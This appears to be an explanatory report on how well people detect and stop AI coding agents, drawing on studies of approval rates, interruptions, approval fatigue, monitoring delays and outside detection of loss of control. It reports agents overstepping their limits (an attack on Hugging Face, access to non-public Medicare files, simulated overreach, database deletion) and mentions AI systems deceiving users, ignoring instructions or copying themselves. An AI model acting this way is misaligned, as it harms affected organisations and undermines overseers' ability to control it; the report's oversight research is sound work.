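Understanding is harder to time, because a log shows when someone opened a record but not when they understood it. The examiner can ask what the agent did and which systems it affected, and time the first correct answer. The time to stop runs from the person's decision to stop until the last action by any agent involved, including agents to which the first one passed work. It includes any delay in finding and pressing the stop button. A supervisor who halts only the agent on her screen may leave the others running.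 Organisations should report the slowest responses along with the average, because slow responses matter more than average ones, as they do in driving.

Few developers seem to keep track of what their agents do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing the agents' actions.

Detection can take days even at a company that builds agents. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) records that OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. By then the attack had been over for a week, so a faster stop button would have made no difference.

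The other delay was longer, at least 44 days. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. These delays cover only the time it took to notice the incidents. They also come only from incidents that were discovered, so they can't show how long detection usually takes.

### Approving, automating and interrupting

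By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Like a low override rate, this figure could mean that the requests were sound or that users approved them without checking.

Users can also turn on automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used it for the entire session about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 did so more than 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

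These figures compare people at different levels of experience, so they may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Baumann and colleagues independently found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over the eight months of data. Over the same period, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. This does not contradict Anthropic's finding, because the study tracked interruptions over calendar time, not as each user gained experience. But it gives no sign that users as a whole are interrupting more as agents do more of the work.

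The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In Baumann and colleagues' independent data, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. An agent that seldom asks leaves the user to notice when it has misunderstood. Anthropic was studying its own product, and Baumann and colleagues' users had opted into public logging and may not be typical.

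Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis of Claude Code, reports that people were barely involved in 83% of the very longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. A turn in that study ends when the user types something, so users type little during long turns whether they are watching closely or away. The 83% figure therefore doesn't show that they had stopped supervising the agent.

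### Lapsed review or active watching

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The Decoder, a news site, was less reassured by the same data and concluded that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

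Other evidence also suggests that users are still watching. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after 45.7% of turns. Developers do not necessarily want to approve everything, however. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 11 preferred the agent to check in at milestones. But 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code, which they would need to recognise a mistake.

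The opposing interpretation is that people have stopped reviewing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes action-by-action oversight as "already showing strain". It notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, have identified approval fatigue as a core weakness: users get used to the requests and approve them without scrutiny. (Companies that sell agents also have a commercial reason to prefer fewer requests.)

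Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review requests less closely, with no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not meant to be representative.

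Careless approval may also be partly due to unclear requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request didn't make clear what the user was agreeing to, for example because it named a program without showing what the program would do. The study can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people don't report the sessions in which it caused no trouble.

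In the most direct test, a simulated agent went beyond what its users had asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving each action, leaving approval to an automated reviewer, and applying rules that users wrote beforehand. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, summarise what appears to be the same experiment, with 113 participants. The users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. The experiment measures whether people recognise and block a bad action, which is closer to meaningful human control than a count of their clicks. Its results cast doubt on both approving each action and writing rules in advance.

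Each interpretation is probably right about part of the work. Users do seem to watch whether the agent is doing what they want, but that doesn't mean they are watching for danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may simply be rarer than misunderstandings. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help. A rising interruption rate therefore doesn't show that people are catching dangerous actions more often.

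Watching also can't replace approval when an action is quick and irreversible. A request for approval comes before the action, but an interruption usually comes after the agent has started, and an objection at the end of a turn comes even later. If an agent deletes a database in two seconds, a user who interrupts after five is too late to save the data. It makes sense to let agents do reversible work unattended and ask for approval before the rest, though a person still has to read those requests properly. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft similarly argues for sending people only the actions with a high impact or an uncertain result.

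An employer could test whether its staff stop more dangerous actions when they approve each action or when they watch the agent work. It would plant harmless versions of such actions in both kinds of session and compare how many users stopped before the damage would have occurred. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how people's acceptance rates change as they tire, and whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim at the same time, which might encourage people to check less. A user who accepts 90% of requests in the morning and 99% of similar requests in the evening is probably reading fewer of them. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

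### When the whole system is too slow

Even attentive users can fail if the system gives them information too late. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyse this with a safety engineering method that treats oversight as a loop. A controller, which may be a person, receives information about a process and acts to keep it within safe limits. The analyst looks for ways that each part of the loop, or a delay between parts, could contribute to a loss of control.

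The loop can fail even when every part works as designed. In the payment example, the log and the recall might both do so, yet their delays together use up 45 of the 60 seconds available. The framework covers a simple loop and doesn't yet fully address systems with several AI agents, where such delays could be harder to trace.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method and two related ones to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents on its own software. Their definition of loss of control likewise depends on whether people can still intervene in time. Their analysis identifies several conditions under which oversight could fail:

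| Condition | Why oversight fails | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Slow procedures | Someone sees the problem, but the rules for making decisions delay the stop command | Time from alert to intervention |
| Late feedback | Monitoring starts after a session ends, when the agent's changes may already be in use | Share of changes accepted before monitoring finishes |
| Controls that loosen together | Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarms that never find anything, and reviewers get more work | Number and age of exceptions; work per reviewer |
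| A new model under old monitoring | The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring was set up for the previous model | Time since anyone last adjusted the monitoring |
| Explanations that steer the reviewer | The reviewer reads the agent's account first and looks for confirmation of it | Miss rate with and without the explanation |
| Standards set by the agent | The agent's earlier code and tests become the benchmark for its later work | Share of tests that the agent wrote |

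Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking exceptions, reviewers' workload and the time from alert to intervention. The other indicators follow from the conditions but are untested. In one finding, they compare a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed at which agents act. At six actions a minute, an agent would take 180 actions before the monitoring caught up.

The people who oversee agents in the imaginary company also rely on software to flag suspicious sessions, filter the results and write summaries. They examine a minority of cases in depth. If the software misses a certain kind of problem, they never learn of it and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

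An examiner who plants errors only among the flagged cases would not detect how often the software misses harmful actions. Suppose the software flags 60% of harmful actions and reviewers recognise 90% of those. The reviewers would score 90% on the test, but the software and reviewers together would catch only 54% of harmful actions. The examiner should therefore plant errors in the agents' activity before the software filters it, and have people read a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag.

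Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and had no operational data, so they can't say whether any of these conditions exists at a real company. They used a language model to suggest some of the ways oversight could fail, and most of their analysis of gradual decline assumes that agents are not trying to evade monitoring. The documents name someone with authority to expand an agent's use but nobody with authority to reduce it, though such a person may exist. A company could check by asking its staff who would make that decision tonight, then timing how long it takes to reach that person.

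### What outsiders can see

People outside AI companies also have an interest in detecting loss of control, since they may suffer the consequences. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone could detect it from public information, using methods developed for tracking weapons programmes and hackers. After interviewing 14 experts, they list 12 kinds of evidence and rate how feasible each would be to collect.

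Conversations that users publish are among the most promising sources of evidence. An outsider can search them for cases in which an AI system deceived someone or ignored an instruction. Public code, databases of AI incidents and institutions' purchasing records are also fairly easy to study. Evidence that an AI system is copying itself to other computers would be more valuable, but the paper rates it as hard to collect unless regulators can get access to private data.

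Bollinger and colleagues emphasize network traffic to the few cloud companies whose computers run the most capable models. An agent that relies on such a model has to contact it repeatedly, which leaves a trail. They argue that outsiders could pursue their main lines of investigation without the cooperation of leading AI developers. However, the cloud companies hold much of this traffic data, so investigators would still need their cooperation. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer would leave investigators less to find.

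Most of this evidence concerns what an AI system did, and often whether it escaped human direction. Little of it shows whether the people in charge could have noticed and stopped the system. The paper observes that as agents prove useful, operators check the agents' work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Detecting this requires records of how people respond to the agent, such as approval times and unopened alerts, which are usually private. *SWE-chat* is an exception because the developers it covers agreed to publish their sessions, but a company handling confidential data is unlikely to do the same.

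Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information isn't enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they have not validated their methods on real incidents. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks after they finished the paper shows both the value and the limits of outside evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified the likely source, but someone who knows about an attack can't stop the agents responsible without knowing whose they are.

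According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. Evaluators and auditors could measure detection and stopping times if the companies let them read the logs and run unannounced drills, whereas written procedures alone would show them only how quickly people are supposed to respond.
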